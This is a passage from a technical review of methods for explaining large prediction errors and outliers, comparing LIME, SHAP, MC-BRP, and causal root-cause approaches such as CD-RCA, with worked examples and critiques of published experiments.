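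They acknowledge this limit. For the Boston outlier, they suggest that a buyer might see a bargain, while a model developer might suspect that the model has not captured how rooms and residents' status relate to price. The scores "may not decisively pinpoint the exact interpretation", they write, but offer clues to both the buyer and the developer.

### How often the methods pick the same inputs

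Idé and Abe checked how far their methods agreed with LIME and SHAP on the five worst outliers in each data set. One of their measures takes the quarter of inputs with the largest scores, ignoring signs, and reports the share that two methods have in common:

| Methods compared | Boston | California | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood compensation and LIME | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Likelihood compensation and SHAP | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
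| Generative perturbation analysis and LIME | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Generative perturbation analysis and SHAP | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The agreement is high, given that LIME and SHAP ignore the observed value here. Idé and Abe conclude that both methods are useful for selecting important features, so an engineer who only wants a shortlist of inputs to check might lose little by using them. The signs are less reliable. For the California outliers, likelihood compensation and LIME shared all of their top inputs but gave opposite signs to 52 per cent of the inputs.

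Fifteen outliers are not many, and the results seem sensitive to the set-up, since LIME's agreement in Boston falls from 0.80 to 0.27 when LIME is compared with the newer method. More importantly, nobody knew which inputs, if any, were at fault in these cases, so the table shows only how often the methods agree, and two methods can agree on the wrong input.

### Ranges of reasonable values

In *Why Does My Model Fail?*, Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2020) took a different approach for analysts at Ahold Delhaize, a large Dutch retailer. Their model predicted the sales of individual stores over four-week periods from 45 features, including finances, staffing and floor space. They trained boosted trees on 21,415 observations from 2010 to 2013 and tested them on 12,239 from 2014 and 2015. The model explained 96 per cent of the variance in sales. They called an error large if it exceeded the third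 quartile of all errors by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range. About 4 per cent of predictions had errors this large.

They first tried LIME and compared its five most important features for large errors with those for ordinary predictions:

| Feature | Large errors | Ordinary predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising costs | 18.8% | 18.7% |
| Contract hours | 17.5% | 17.9% |
| Number of transactions | 15.1% | 15.6% |
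| Floor surface | 12.4% | 12.2% |
| Headcount | 12.3% | 13.4% |
| Month | 10.9% | 9.4% |

The two columns are almost the same. Lucic and colleagues describe the percentages as shares of cases, but they are too small for that, since every case has five top features. They are probably shares of all top-five places across the cases. Advertising would then be in the top five for about 94 per cent of cases in both groups, so close to the maximum that a difference could hardly show. The comparison also ignores the order, size and sign of the scores. It is still a fair test of what an analyst would see, because an analyst cannot use a list that hardly changes to explain why one prediction went wrong and another did not.

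LIME's second drawback for this task was that its linear approximation of the model has its own error, which could be large when sales run into the millions.

Their alternative is called Monte Carlo Bounds for Reasonable Predictions, or MC-BRP. It works in five steps.

1. Use LIME to choose the five most important features for the case.
2. For each feature, find the normal range among cases that the model predicted reasonably well, leaving out extreme values.
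3. Draw 10,000 random values from that range, put each one into the case in place of the recorded value, and run the model.
4. Keep the altered copies whose predictions are close enough to the actual sales that the error is no longer large.
5. For each feature, report the mean of the kept values plus or minus one standard deviation as the reasonable range, together with the direction in which the feature moves the prediction.

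The method uses the observed value in the fourth step, so its answer depends on the error. But it can give ranges only for features that LIME has selected. In the running example, it would find acceptable values for either input on its own, so it also could not identify the failed sensor.

Lucic and colleagues give an example in which all five features are above their ranges:

| Feature | Recorded value | Reasonable range |
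|---|---|---|
| Contract hours | 9,628 | 4,140–6,565 |
| Advertising costs | 18,161 | 8,290–15,322 |
| Number of transactions | 97,332 | 51,219–75,600 |
| Headcount | 226 | 95–153 |
| Floor surface | 2,014 | 972–1,725 |

Sales rise with each of these features, so the model must have predicted too much. The five rows may all reflect the store's size, since a large store has more staff, more floor space and more customers. An analyst learns that the store sold less than the model predicts for a store this size. The ranges would look the same whether the cause was a new competitor, roadworks outside or a mistake in the sales record.

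Lucic and colleagues assume that large errors come from unusual feature values. To check this, they ran the method on the whole test set and found that all five top features were out of range in 48 per cent of the large errors and 24 per cent of the ordinary predictions. The difference is real but modest. If large errors make up 4 per cent of the test set, only about 8 per cent of the cases with all five features out of range are large errors, because ordinary predictions are so much more common.

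Seventy-five people from the retailer and the University of Amsterdam took part in a test of the explanations. The 44 in the treatment group saw MC-BRP explanations. In each of two cases, 84.1 per cent of them correctly judged from a store's feature values and the ranges whether the prediction would have a large error. In a third case, 75 per cent correctly said how to change the inputs to get a reasonable prediction. Comparing the values with the ranges is enough to answer these questions, so the results show that most people could read the table, but not that anyone found out why sales had been lower or higher than predicted.

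Participants also rated four statements about the model. People who had seen the explanations agreed more strongly that they understood why the model made large errors. The difference was highly significant overall and held for both practitioners and researchers. Seeing the explanations made no significant difference to whether people trusted the model, supported using it or thought its outputs mostly reasonable. A good explanation of a large error can be a reason to trust a model less, so the lack of increased trust isn't necessarily a failure.

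The 31 people in the control group saw no explanation. Lucic and colleagues had tried giving test users LIME explanations instead, but the users could not make sense of the questions about errors. The study therefore shows that people feel they understand errors better with MC-BRP than with no explanation, but it does not compare MC-BRP with LIME or SHAP. The researchers also recruited the treatment group before the control group rather than assigning people at random, although the two groups' initial attitudes to the model did not differ significantly.

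### Later methods

*A Bayesian explanation of machine learning models based on modes* (Long, 2024) also works backwards from the observed value, but takes into account which inputs are common. It estimates the "true" inputs as the most probable ones given that value. The estimate doesn't use the recorded inputs, so in the running example it would be the same whatever the sensors had recorded.

Long then explains how far the outcome lies from the most common outcome, or mode, not from the prediction. An unusual outcome would still get an explanation even if the model had predicted it perfectly. The choice of a typical case can also decide how the inputs rank. In one test, the outcome is the sum of three inputs, each clustered around 0, 4 and 8. To explain an outcome of −6.2, Long compares it with the mode of 15.7 and takes inputs of roughly (8, 8, 0) as typical. The three inputs then receive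 48, 45 and 7 per cent of the responsibility, while SHAP gives them about a third each. But inputs near (8, 0, 8) have about the same sum and are roughly three-quarters as probable under the same distributions. Using them as the typical case would make the third input important and the second unimportant.

None of these methods accounts for how the inputs affect one another. If one faulty component disturbs several readings in turn, the search may correct the last reading in the chain and leave the first one unchanged. Some newer work on outliers starts from a causal model instead. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) scores the causal model's noise terms rather than the observed variables, so a variable gets a high score when its own noise term makes the case unlikely.

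## Tracing an error through a causal graph

With a causal model, an analyst can ask where a disturbance began instead of which readings look unusual after it has spread. Researchers at Amazon developed a method for this that applies to any measured quantity that takes an extreme value, such as the response time of a website. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, and *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers* (Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues, 2022) revised it. Neither paper deals with the errors of a prediction model, but Yokoyama and colleagues later extended the method to them.

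### How unusual a value is

The method explains an outlier score. For a value x of a variable X, the score is

S(x) = −ln P(τ(X) ≥ τ(x)).

Here τ measures how extreme a value is, and can be the value itself or its distance from the mean. P is the probability that a value in normal operation is at least as extreme as x. A value that only 1 case in 100 would match or exceed scores 4.6, and a 1-in-10,000 value scores 9.2. Because the score is based on a probability, an analyst can compare the score of a temperature with that of a flow.

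An effect can be slightly more extreme than its cause, so the variable with the highest outlier score may not be the source of an error. Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues give the example Y = X + N, where X and N are independent, with means of 0 and standard deviations of 1. If X is 2 and N is 1, then Y is 3, which is 2.1 standard deviations from its mean, while X is only 2 from its own. Yet that value of Y is not very surprising given the high value of X. They also prove that if one variable scores at least c, the chance that another scores at least c + δ is at most e^(−δ). A moderate outlier therefore seldom comes with a much stronger one, which partly supports blaming the variable with the highest score.

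The useful comparison is therefore between a variable's actual value and the value expected from its direct causes. On 16 March 2019, the flow at a station just below where three English rivers meet was 9.6 standard deviations above its mean, but only 2.4 standard deviations above what was expected given the flows measured upstream.

### Redrawing the noise terms

Budhathoki and colleagues divide the outlier score among the noise terms of a structural causal model:

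1. Fit the model's equations to data from normal operation, and record how each noise term is distributed.
2. For the outlier, subtract from each variable the value its equation predicts from its direct causes. The remainder is its noise term. A variable with no causes in the graph is its own noise term.
3. Choose a set I of noise terms to redraw at random from their normal distributions, and hold the rest at their recovered values.
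4. Run the equations many times, find the proportion of runs in which the target is at least as extreme as it really was, and take minus the logarithm of that proportion as v(I).
5. Repeat this for every set, and divide the total among the noise terms with Shapley values.

If the analyst redraws nothing, the equations reproduce the outlier every time and v is 0. If the analyst redraws everything, the system is back in normal operation and v is the full outlier score. The individual scores therefore sum to the outlier score.

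The Shapley formula is the same as in SHAP, but the game is different. The players are noise terms instead of the model's inputs, and the total is the outlier score of an observation instead of a prediction minus the average prediction.

The cooling system described earlier is a chain of this kind, in which the valve position (X₁) sets the flow (X₂) and the flow sets the temperature (Y). Suppose the valve position is normally distributed with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in the flow and the noise in the temperature are also normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 3 respectively. The temperature then averages 62 degrees and reaches 74 or more on about 1 day in 96, which gives a reading of 74 an outlier score of 4.6.

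One day the valve sticks at 2. The flow is 2 and the temperature is 74. The flow is extreme too, 2.8 standard deviations below its mean. But the valve position predicts a flow of 2, so the flow's noise term is 0. The flow predicts a temperature of 80 − 3 × 2 = 74, so the temperature's noise term is also 0. Only the valve's noise term is unusual, at −4.

| Noise terms redrawn | Chance of 74 degrees or more | v |
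|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Flow, temperature, or both | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Valve only | 0.00003 | 10.4 |
| Valve and one other | 0.0023 | 6.1 |
| All three | 0.0105 | 4.6 |

Redrawing the flow's noise term hardly matters while the valve is stuck, because the machine stays hot either way. Redrawing the valve's noise term makes 74 degrees almost impossible. The Shapley values are 6.5 for the valve and −1.0 each for the flow and the temperature. The last two are negative because, once the valve is back to normal, redrawing the flow's noise term makes 74 degrees more likely than keeping it at its recorded value of 0.

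If the blocked pipe considered earlier had been at fault instead, the flow would have scored 6.5 and the valve −1.0. If the machine itself had been at fault, the temperature would have scored 6.5. LIME and SHAP could not distinguish these three faults.

### When the blame looks wrong

These scores reward rarity, which can conflict with a common-sense idea of how much each cause contributed. Suppose Y = 10X + N, where X and N have standard deviations of 1 and both happen to equal 2. Y is then 22, and X accounts for 20 of it. The method nevertheless splits the blame equally, because redrawing either term alone leaves the same chance of reaching 22. Budhathoki and colleagues discuss this kind of example and conclude that the scores need not follow the strength of an effect. (A slip in their algebra makes the ranking seem to depend on the size of the noise terms, but the two scores are equal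 whatever that size is.)

The strict threshold causes this oddity. A slightly smaller N would give a Y of 21.5, which any engineer would call the same outlier, but the method counts it as a return to normal. If the analyst lowers the threshold by 10 per cent, to 19.8, X gets about 87 per cent of the blame. Budhathoki and colleagues mention this remedy but do not adopt it, because it adds another setting to choose. They argue that the problem fades when there are many variables.

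Small probabilities are also hard to estimate. In one of their tests, Yokoyama and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of the noise terms. In the cooling example, redrawing only the valve's noise term gives 74 degrees about 3 times in 100,000, so most runs of 10,000 samples would contain no such case and the estimated probability would be zero. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so the software has to substitute some minimum probability, and the valve's score then depends partly on that minimum.

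### Adding the prediction error

Yokoyama and colleagues call their version causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis (CD-RCA). It treats the prediction error as the target and estimates the causal graph from data instead of requiring an expert to supply it.

1. Run the prediction model on past cases and record the inputs, the outcome and the error for each.
2. Apply a causal discovery algorithm to all of these variables, treating the outcome and the error as nodes like any other.
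3. For every node, fit an equation in which the variable equals a function of its direct causes plus noise, and fit a distribution to the noise.
4. Recover the noise terms for the case with the large error.
5. Redraw them set by set, as above, and compute a Shapley value for each input, for the outcome and for the error itself.

The error's own noise term can receive part of the attribution. A large share there is a useful warning that the fitted equations do not account for the error.

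The contribution of variable p, when the analyst has already redrawn the terms in I, is

φ(p | I) = S(r* | I ∪ {p}) − S(r* | I),

where r* is the error to be explained. This has the same sign as the formula in Budhathoki and colleagues. The 2019 formula looks reversed because its sets list the terms that stay fixed, but it gives the same difference. Yokoyama and colleagues' description in words is more confusing. They say that redrawing a term removes its contribution to the score, which suggests that the score should fall when the analyst redraws the culprit. It rises, as it did from 0 to 10.4 for the valve. S(r* | I) measures how surprising the original error would be if the terms in I were back to normal. It does not measure how unusual the newly simulated errors are, and an analyst who programmed it that way would need the opposite sign.

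In a time series, an effect may appear hours after its cause. CD-RCA therefore treats each variable at each time lag as a separate node, scores every node, and adds up each variable's scores over the lags. Three inputs, the outcome and the error, each at three points in time, make 15 nodes and 32,768 sets of noise terms to consider. The sum is easy to read, but it doesn't show when the disturbance began, and a positive score at one lag can cancel a negative score at another.

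### What has to be true

CD-RCA assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones. Rain was such a variable in Budhathoki and colleagues' analysis of the English rivers, because it feeds all the tributaries and the river below them. A regression could have attributed water to one tributary when the same rain had brought it in elsewhere. They avoided the regression by assuming that all the water measured upstream arrives downstream, so the noise term is the downstream flow minus the total upstream flow. Their method can tolerate hidden common causes if someone supplies the right equations. CD-RCA is more vulnerable to them because it has to learn both the graph and the equations from data. Yokoyama and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a discovery algorithm that allows for hidden causes.

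Even without hidden causes, the data may not show which way the arrows point. If all the relationships are linear and all the noise is normally distributed, as in the cooling example, the chain fits the data equally well with its arrows reversed. In the reversed graph nothing causes the temperature, so the temperature would get all the blame for its own extreme value. *Identifying Patient-Specific Root Causes with the Heteroscedastic Noise Model* (Strobl and Lasko, 2022) proves that the direction is generally recoverable for a broad class of nonlinear models, in which the spread of the noise may depend on a variable's causes. The paper also used noise-based Shapley values without a known graph before CD-RCA did, but to explain a patient's diagnosis rather than a prediction error.

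The analyst must also be able to recover the noise terms. Subtraction recovers them when the noise is added to the rest of the equation. If two noise values could produce the same reading, the analyst can't tell which one occurred.

Finally, the equations have to describe the system during the failure as well as before it. If the valve position and flow are both 6 and the temperature is 74, the temperature's noise term is 12. But the coolant may instead have become less effective, removing 1 degree per unit of flow instead of 3, which also gives 80 − 1 × 6 = 74. The method correctly points to the temperature in both cases, but the repairs are different. Budhathoki and colleagues note that an unlikely noise term means either that the equation failed for this case or that the noise behaved unexpectedly.

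### Can a graph learned in normal operation contain the failure?

CD-RCA learns how variables affect the error from cases of normal operation. Suppose a model predicts the temperature from the flow and has learned the equation perfectly, so f = 80 − 3 × flow. Its error is then the temperature's noise term. In normal operation, that noise is unrelated to the valve or the flow, so a discovery algorithm should find no path from either of them to the error.

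The PC algorithm, one of the options Yokoyama and colleagues suggest, would draw an arrow from the error to the temperature. It would do so because the flow and the error are unrelated on their own but become related once the temperature is known, which usually indicates that they are separate causes of the temperature. An analyst can forbid arrows that leave the error, since the error is calculated last. The algorithm would then draw an arrow from the temperature to the error, and the best linear fit would add a third of a degree of error for each degree of temperature. A stuck valve that heats the machine by 12 degrees would appear to add 4 degrees to the error. Its true effect on the error would be zero, because the model would predict the higher temperature correctly.

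Now suppose the model is accurate at ordinary flows but breaks down below 3. A stuck valve can then cause a large error. But the flow falls below 3 on only about 1.7 per cent of normal days, so a year of daily data would contain only about six examples of how low flow affects the error. There would be even fewer examples of failures further from normal operation.

Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues raise the same difficulty for noise-based attribution in general in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (2024). They call the problem "statistically ill-posed" because it relies on fitted equations where data are scarce. This is especially a problem for CD-RCA, because the equation for the error may have to extrapolate in the same region where the prediction model failed.

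A graph learned in normal operation can still be useful if the model makes errors then too. For example, small everyday errors that grow with the flow would reveal a path that a large disturbance could later follow. This may help explain why CD-RCA did better than the other methods in Yokoyama and colleagues' simulations.

Part of the problem seems avoidable. CD-RCA fits an equation for the error, as it does for every other variable, but the error is already known to be the outcome minus the model's prediction. An analyst could instead draw arrows to the error from the outcome and every model input, and compute the error by running the actual model. The simulated errors would then include the model's failures outside its normal range. However, the equations linking the valve, the flow and the temperature would still have to hold during the failure.

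A faulty sensor can make the method blame the wrong variable even if the graph and equations are right for the real system. Suppose the true flow is 6 and the temperature is 62, but the flow meter reads 2. The perfect model predicts 74 and is wrong by 12 degrees. The recovered noise terms are −4 for the flow and −12 for the temperature. Since the error equals the temperature's noise term, the temperature gets all the blame and the flow gets none. The method treats the reading as the true flow, so the machine appears cooler than its flow can explain. Giving the true flow its own node would correct the graph, but nobody has measured the true flow, so it would be a hidden common cause of the reading and the temperature.

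### Variants

*Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) allows the links between variables to fail as well as the variables themselves. In its example, two servers work properly but the connection between them is slow. The method gives every coefficient in the causal model a probability distribution, estimates the coefficients again from a batch of abnormal cases, and treats the change in each one as that link's noise term. For the cooling system, this could distinguish a coolant that has lost its effect from a machine that always runs 12 degrees too hot, but only if the batch includes days with different flows.

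They also replace Shapley values with integrated gradients, following a line from normal noise terms to the recovered ones. Computation then grows in proportion to the number of nodes and links instead of doubling with each one. Their method relies on Gaussian noise. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* relaxes this requirement by training a neural network to estimate how the log probability of a case changes as each noise term changes. It lets the spread of the noise depend on a variable's causes and does not need the original data to explain a new case. Its scores satisfy three of the four usual Shapley axioms but not symmetry, so a variable's place in the causal order can affect its score. Both methods still need a causal graph.

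Weilbach, Gerwinn and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems*, deal with changed equations in systems that evolve over time. They fit one model to normal data and another to normal and faulty data together. Then, for one variable at one moment, they restore the normal equation and a normal noise term and check whether the failure disappears. To save time, they test these repairs individually rather than in every combination. This is reasonable when a failure has a single cause, but it can miss two simultaneous faults if repairing either one alone doesn't remove the failure.

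Other researchers try to use less causal knowledge. Orchard, Okati and colleagues (2025), in the published version of the paper by Okati and colleagues, treat the anomaly as a changed mechanism and note that analysts often have only one example of it. They prove that anomalies with low outlier scores are unlikely to cause anomalies with high ones in polytrees, which are graphs with at most one route between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. This partly justifies ranking variables by their outlier scores when nobody knows the equations. The ranking would have correctly identified the stuck valve, which scores 10.4, compared with 6.1 for the flow and 4.6 for the temperature.

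### Falls in average accuracy

A model can perform worse overall when a hospital, factory or company starts using it on new data. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh et al., 2022) also uses Shapley values to explain this kind of drop. The players are the distributions in the causal model, one for each variable given its direct causes. The value of a coalition is the change in average loss when only the distributions in that coalition switch from the old data's version to the new data's.

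Suppose a model predicts 2x, which was correct on the old data apart from noise. In the new data the outcome is 3x plus the same noise, and the mean of x has risen from 0 to 2, while its variance is still 1. If only the distribution of x had changed, the average squared error would have stayed the same. If only the relationship between x and the outcome had changed, the error would have risen by 1. Together, the two changes raise the error by 5. Shapley values attribute 2 of that increase to the shift in x and 3 to the changed relationship, even though the shift in x would not have raised the error by itself.

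Nobody can observe the model's average loss when only one of the two changes has happened, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it by reweighting the old cases. If older patients are three times as common in the new hospital, each older patient in the old data counts three times as much. They train classifiers to tell old cases from new ones and calculate the weights from the classifiers' outputs. This works only if the new values also occurred in the old data, because patients who are missing from the old data can't be reweighted.

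The causal graph matters because the same rise in error can have different causes. Zhang and colleagues consider a model f(x) = φx and two possible systems. In the first, x causes y and the mean of x shifts from μ₁ to μ₂. In the second, y causes x and the mean of y shifts from μ₁ to μ₂. If the noise has a variance of 1, the average squared error rises by (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²) in both systems. The shift in the distribution of x is responsible in the first system and the shift in the distribution of y in the second, so we can't identify the cause from the size of the rise alone.

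They also describe how an analyst might use SHAP for this task, by finding the inputs whose distributions have changed and dividing the fall among them in proportion to their SHAP scores. They point out that this method can blame only the model's inputs. In the example above, x is the only input, so it would get all 5 points.

In a case study, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care units in the US Midwest and tested it on 250 patients from the South. They had removed many older patients from the Midwestern training data, so they knew that age was part of the problem. The method attributed 29.5 per cent of the rise in the model's error to age. Adding older patients to the training data then reduced the gap between the regions by 36.6 per cent. The result is encouraging because the attribution led to an effective fix. However, the researchers had introduced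 the fault themselves, and they assumed a causal graph based partly on earlier causal discovery.

Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, applied the approach to models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. Their data covered 53 patients, four medical centres and seven experts who outlined the lesions by hand. When they trained a model on one expert's outlines and tested it on another's, differences between the experts' outlines accounted for an average loss of 7.4 per cent in a measure of overlap, compared with 1.6 per cent for differences in the images. When they tested on a new centre instead, the images accounted for 6.5 per cent and the outlines for 2.6 per cent. This is the pattern one would expect, but the results varied between comparisons by more than these averages,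 and Gordaliza and colleagues say the method still needs testing on data where the true causes are known.

Some later methods don't require a full causal graph. Performance may change more for some groups of cases than for others, and *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) estimates how much of that variation a proposed change in some variables would explain. Because it relies on less causal knowledge, it has to hypothesise what those changes look like. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) attributes a decline in performance to shifted inputs, including ones with missing values or signs of failing hardware.

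These methods can still fail to distinguish a change in the world from a fault in the data. The average age might rise because a hospital admits older patients or because a program has started miscalculating ages. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) proposes adding the data-processing steps to the causal graph, so that a failed job that fills a column with missing values counts as a separate changed mechanism. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that records of how each input was produced can locate such a fault but do not show its effect on the model. It measures that effect by testing data faults and population changes together.

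## Tests of which method finds the true cause

Researchers can check whether a method finds the true cause only when they already know the cause, so they usually introduce the fault themselves, in a simulation or a working system. Yokoyama and colleagues introduced faults in a simulation to compare CD-RCA with other attribution methods. Most other tests of causal methods deal with faults in computer systems.

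### The CD-RCA simulation

This is the simulation described earlier, in which X₁ and X₃ drive X₂, and X₂ drives the outcome, Y. With the time lags included, the equations are

X₁(t) = 0.8 X₁(t − 1) + noise
X₂(t) = 3.8 X₁(t − 1) + 0.8 X₃(t − 1) + noise
X₃(t) = 0.8 X₃(t − 1) + noise
Y(t) = 3.8 X₂(t − 1) + noise.

Every noise term is a random number between 0 and 1. Yokoyama and colleagues generated 20,000 time steps and trained a prediction model on the first 10,000. In each of 50 trials, they added 20 to X₁ and used every method to explain the resulting prediction error.

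CD-RCA identified X₁. The other five methods, including LIME and expected integrated gradients, almost never ranked X₁ first and mostly blamed X₂.

The gap is large, but every trial disturbed X₁, so a method that always named X₁ would have scored perfectly and one that always named the last variable before the outcome would have scored zero. If half the trials had disturbed X₂ instead, the methods that favour X₂ would probably have been right about half the time. A second comparison, on data without time lags, also disturbed only X₁.

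The z-score's result may depend on timing. The disturbance raises X₁ by about 42 standard deviations, and one step later it raises X₂ by about 40. If the z-score used each variable's peak, X₁ would score slightly higher on average. But if both variables were scored when X₂ peaks, X₂ would score higher, because X₁ has started to fall by then.

The tests did not include SHAP. They did include expected integrated gradients, a close substitute for SHAP with marginal averaging, so that version would probably have done no better. Other versions might have done better. Suppose the model predicts Y as 3.8 × X₂. The disturbance raises X₂ by 76, so it raises the prediction by about 289. SHAP with conditional averaging would credit X₁ and X₂ with about 144 each, because knowing either one is enough to expect the rise. The asymmetric version that Heskes and colleagues discuss, which always sets causes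 before their effects, would credit nearly all of it to X₁. That version needs to know the order of causes, which the graph estimated by CD-RCA could provide.

### How the choice of predictor affects the result

A model with the correct equation for Y would have made no unusual error, so the large errors must have come from how the fitted model behaved outside its training range. That behavior depends on the kind of model.

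Yokoyama and colleagues used a forecasting scheme from *Optimal model-free prediction from multivariate time series* (Runge, Donner and Kurths, 2015). It has three steps:

1. Search for the direct causes of the outcome with a version of the PC algorithm.
2. Choose the set of these causes that carries the most information about the outcome.
3. Forecast the outcome from that set alone.

Runge and colleagues prove that, in theory, the direct causes contain all the information the past can give about the next value if the noise terms are independent. Other variables add only a risk of fitting noise.

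The only direct cause of Y in the simulation is X₂. If the first step worked as intended, the predictor did not use X₁. LIME, expected integrated gradients, likelihood compensation and generative perturbation analysis then could not have attributed the error to X₁, because changing an input that the model does not use never changes the prediction. In practice the scheme can include extra variables. In an example from TIGRAMITE, a software package that implements the scheme, the search selects four predictors for a variable with only two direct causes. Even if X₁ were included this way, it would have had little influence on the forecast.

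LIME failed to find X₁ partly because of how far ahead the model was forecasting. The result could be different for a model that forecasts two steps ahead. When it makes its forecast, X₂ has not yet taken the value that determines Y, so the model has to use X₁ and X₃. Substituting one equation into the other gives a forecast of 14.44 X₁ + 3.04 X₃ plus a constant, and LIME would rank X₁ first.

For the third step, Runge and colleagues mainly use nearest neighbours. The model finds the past cases most like the present one and averages what happened next, so it can't predict a value higher than any in its training data. In normal operation Y never exceeds 92.2, but the disturbance raises it to about 335, so the model's predictions would typically be more than 240 too low.

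TIGRAMITE accepts other regression models, and its first example uses linear regression. With 10,000 training cases, a linear regression would estimate the slope of 3.8 to within about 0.0015, so raising X₂ by 76 would add an error of only about 0.1, less than the ordinary noise in Y.

Yokoyama and colleagues do not specify which regression they used, and neither linear regression nor nearest neighbours fits their results well. Linear regression would not have made a large error. Nearest neighbours would have, but its predictions are flat so far from the training data, because a slightly different input has the same neighbours. LIME would then have found a slope of zero for every input and could not have singled out X₂. Likelihood compensation uses the same slopes, so it could not have done so either. Expected integrated gradients would still have identified X₂, because it tracks the prediction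 all the way from ordinary values.

A variant that fits a straight line to the nearest neighbours could explain both findings. It would respond to X₂, but a line fitted to a handful of cases and extended so far beyond them could easily have a large error. Whichever model was used, it could not handle the values of X₂, so the methods that attributed the error to X₂ were right about the model.

### Weaker disturbances

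A disturbance of 42 standard deviations is extreme, so Yokoyama and colleagues also tested smaller ones. For these tests, they used the method to explain an unusual value of Y rather than a prediction error, and gave it the true causal graph. They added between 0 and 10 to X₁ or X₂, changed one coefficient to a value between 0.5 and 3, and repeated each combination 50 times.

The first test used a system in which every coefficient was 0.8. The method usually found the disturbed variable once the disturbance was well above 0.5, the average size of a noise term. The exception was when X₂ was disturbed and the effect of X₁ on X₂ was also changed. In that case, the method tended to identify X₁ as the cause if the disturbance was no larger than the new coefficient.

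Yokoyama and colleagues suggest that the effect of X₁ on X₂ outweighed the disturbance. This is hard to reconcile with how the method works. Suppose the method has learned a coefficient of 0.8, which then rises to 2. X₂ will be higher than the old equation predicts, and the difference will go into X₂'s noise term, which should make X₂ look more likely to be the cause. The result makes more sense if the fitted equations already contained the new coefficient. In that case, the test doesn't show how well the method works when a relationship changes.

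The description also places the disturbance and the explained value at the same time step, although a change in X₁ takes two steps to reach Y. This probably does not matter much, because repeating the test without time lags gave similar results.

In a second system, the coefficients ranged from 0.1 to 0.4, and the method often failed to find a disturbance at X₁ unless it was large. Yokoyama and colleagues list this as a weakness, describing it as a case in which the root cause has no effect on the target. But a variable with almost no effect on Y is not the cause of an unusual Y. With the original coefficients, adding 10 to X₁ raises Y by only 0.2, which is within the normal noise, so the method would have been right not to identify X₁ as the cause.

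### Wrong graphs

CD-RCA has to estimate the causal graph, so Yokoyama and colleagues tested what happens when the graph is wrong. They added one, two or three false arrows to the true graph and disturbed X₁. They explained ten unusual cases with each altered graph and repeated the procedure 100 times.

| Disturbance at X₁ | One false arrow | Two false arrows | Three false arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
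| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Each figure is the proportion of cases in which the method identified X₁. This proportion barely changed with the number of false arrows, so Yokoyama and colleagues suggest that the method may work even with a wrong graph. They leave the question of why to future work.

A likely reason is that adding arrows is the least harmful way to get a graph wrong. If someone adds an arrow from X₃ to Y, the software gives X₃ a coefficient close to zero, because X₃ has no effect on Y once X₂ is known. The equation for Y therefore barely changes. Leaving out a true arrow would do more damage. Without the arrow from X₁ to X₂, the method would attribute the whole rise in X₂ to X₂'s own noise and identify X₂ as the cause, as LIME did.

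The size of the disturbance mattered more, probably because the equations in this test have no time lags and X₁ normally lies between 0 and 1. Adding 0.5 to X₁ keeps it in that range half the time, while adding 0.9 does so only a tenth of the time. The test also favoured methods that tend to select the most influential variable, because X₁, the disturbed variable, accounts for 89 per cent of the ordinary variation in Y.

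This experiment also tested explanations of Y itself. Yokoyama and colleagues expect their findings about weak disturbances to hold for prediction errors and cite the experiment with altered graphs as confirmation, but that experiment doesn't involve a prediction error either. None of these experiments tests whether CD-RCA can learn how the variables affect the error, the step that distinguishes it from earlier root-cause methods.

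### The Taisetsu Dam

Yokoyama and colleagues also applied CD-RCA to real forecasts of the water flowing into the Taisetsu Dam in Hokkaido, Japan. They had hourly data from 2019 to 2022, including rainfall at seven points around the dam. They ran the rainfall through a tank model, a simplified physical model in which water collects in a series of tanks and drains out slowly. With three tanks at each point, this gave 21 measures of how much water the soil held. They trained a model on the first three years to forecast the inflow one hour ahead, then explained its five largest errors in 2022.

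The table shows each method's three highest-ranked variables, with scores scaled so that the top score is 1. Points 0 and 2 are upstream on the Ishikari river, which flows into the dam.

| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD-RCA | Point 0, tank 0 (1.00) | Point 2, tank 0 (0.37) | Inflow (−0.14) |
| LIME | Point 1, tank 0 (1.00) | Point 2, tank 2 (−0.80) | Point 3, tank 2 (−0.60) |
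| Expected integrated gradients | Inflow (1.00) | Point 0, tank 0 (0.83) | Point 2, tank 0 (0.48) |
| Likelihood compensation | Point 4, tank 0 (1.00) | Point 1, tank 0 (0.21) | Point 3, tank 0 (−0.15) |
| Generative perturbation analysis | Point 1, tank 0 (1.00) | Point 4, tank 0 (0.99) | Point 1, tank 1 (−0.18) |
| Z-score | Point 0, tank 0 (1.00) | Point 2, tank 0 (0.94) | Point 1, tank 0 (0.36) |

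CD-RCA ranked the two upstream points first. Yokoyama and colleagues suggest that sudden changes upstream, such as unexpected heavy rain, may have caused the rise in inflow, and they call this consistent with "geographical intuition".

Nobody knows what caused these five errors, so the rankings can't be checked against the true causes. Geography is a weak substitute. It shows where the water came from, but a forecast can be wrong for other reasons. A faulty inflow gauge, for example, would cause large errors wherever the rain fell.

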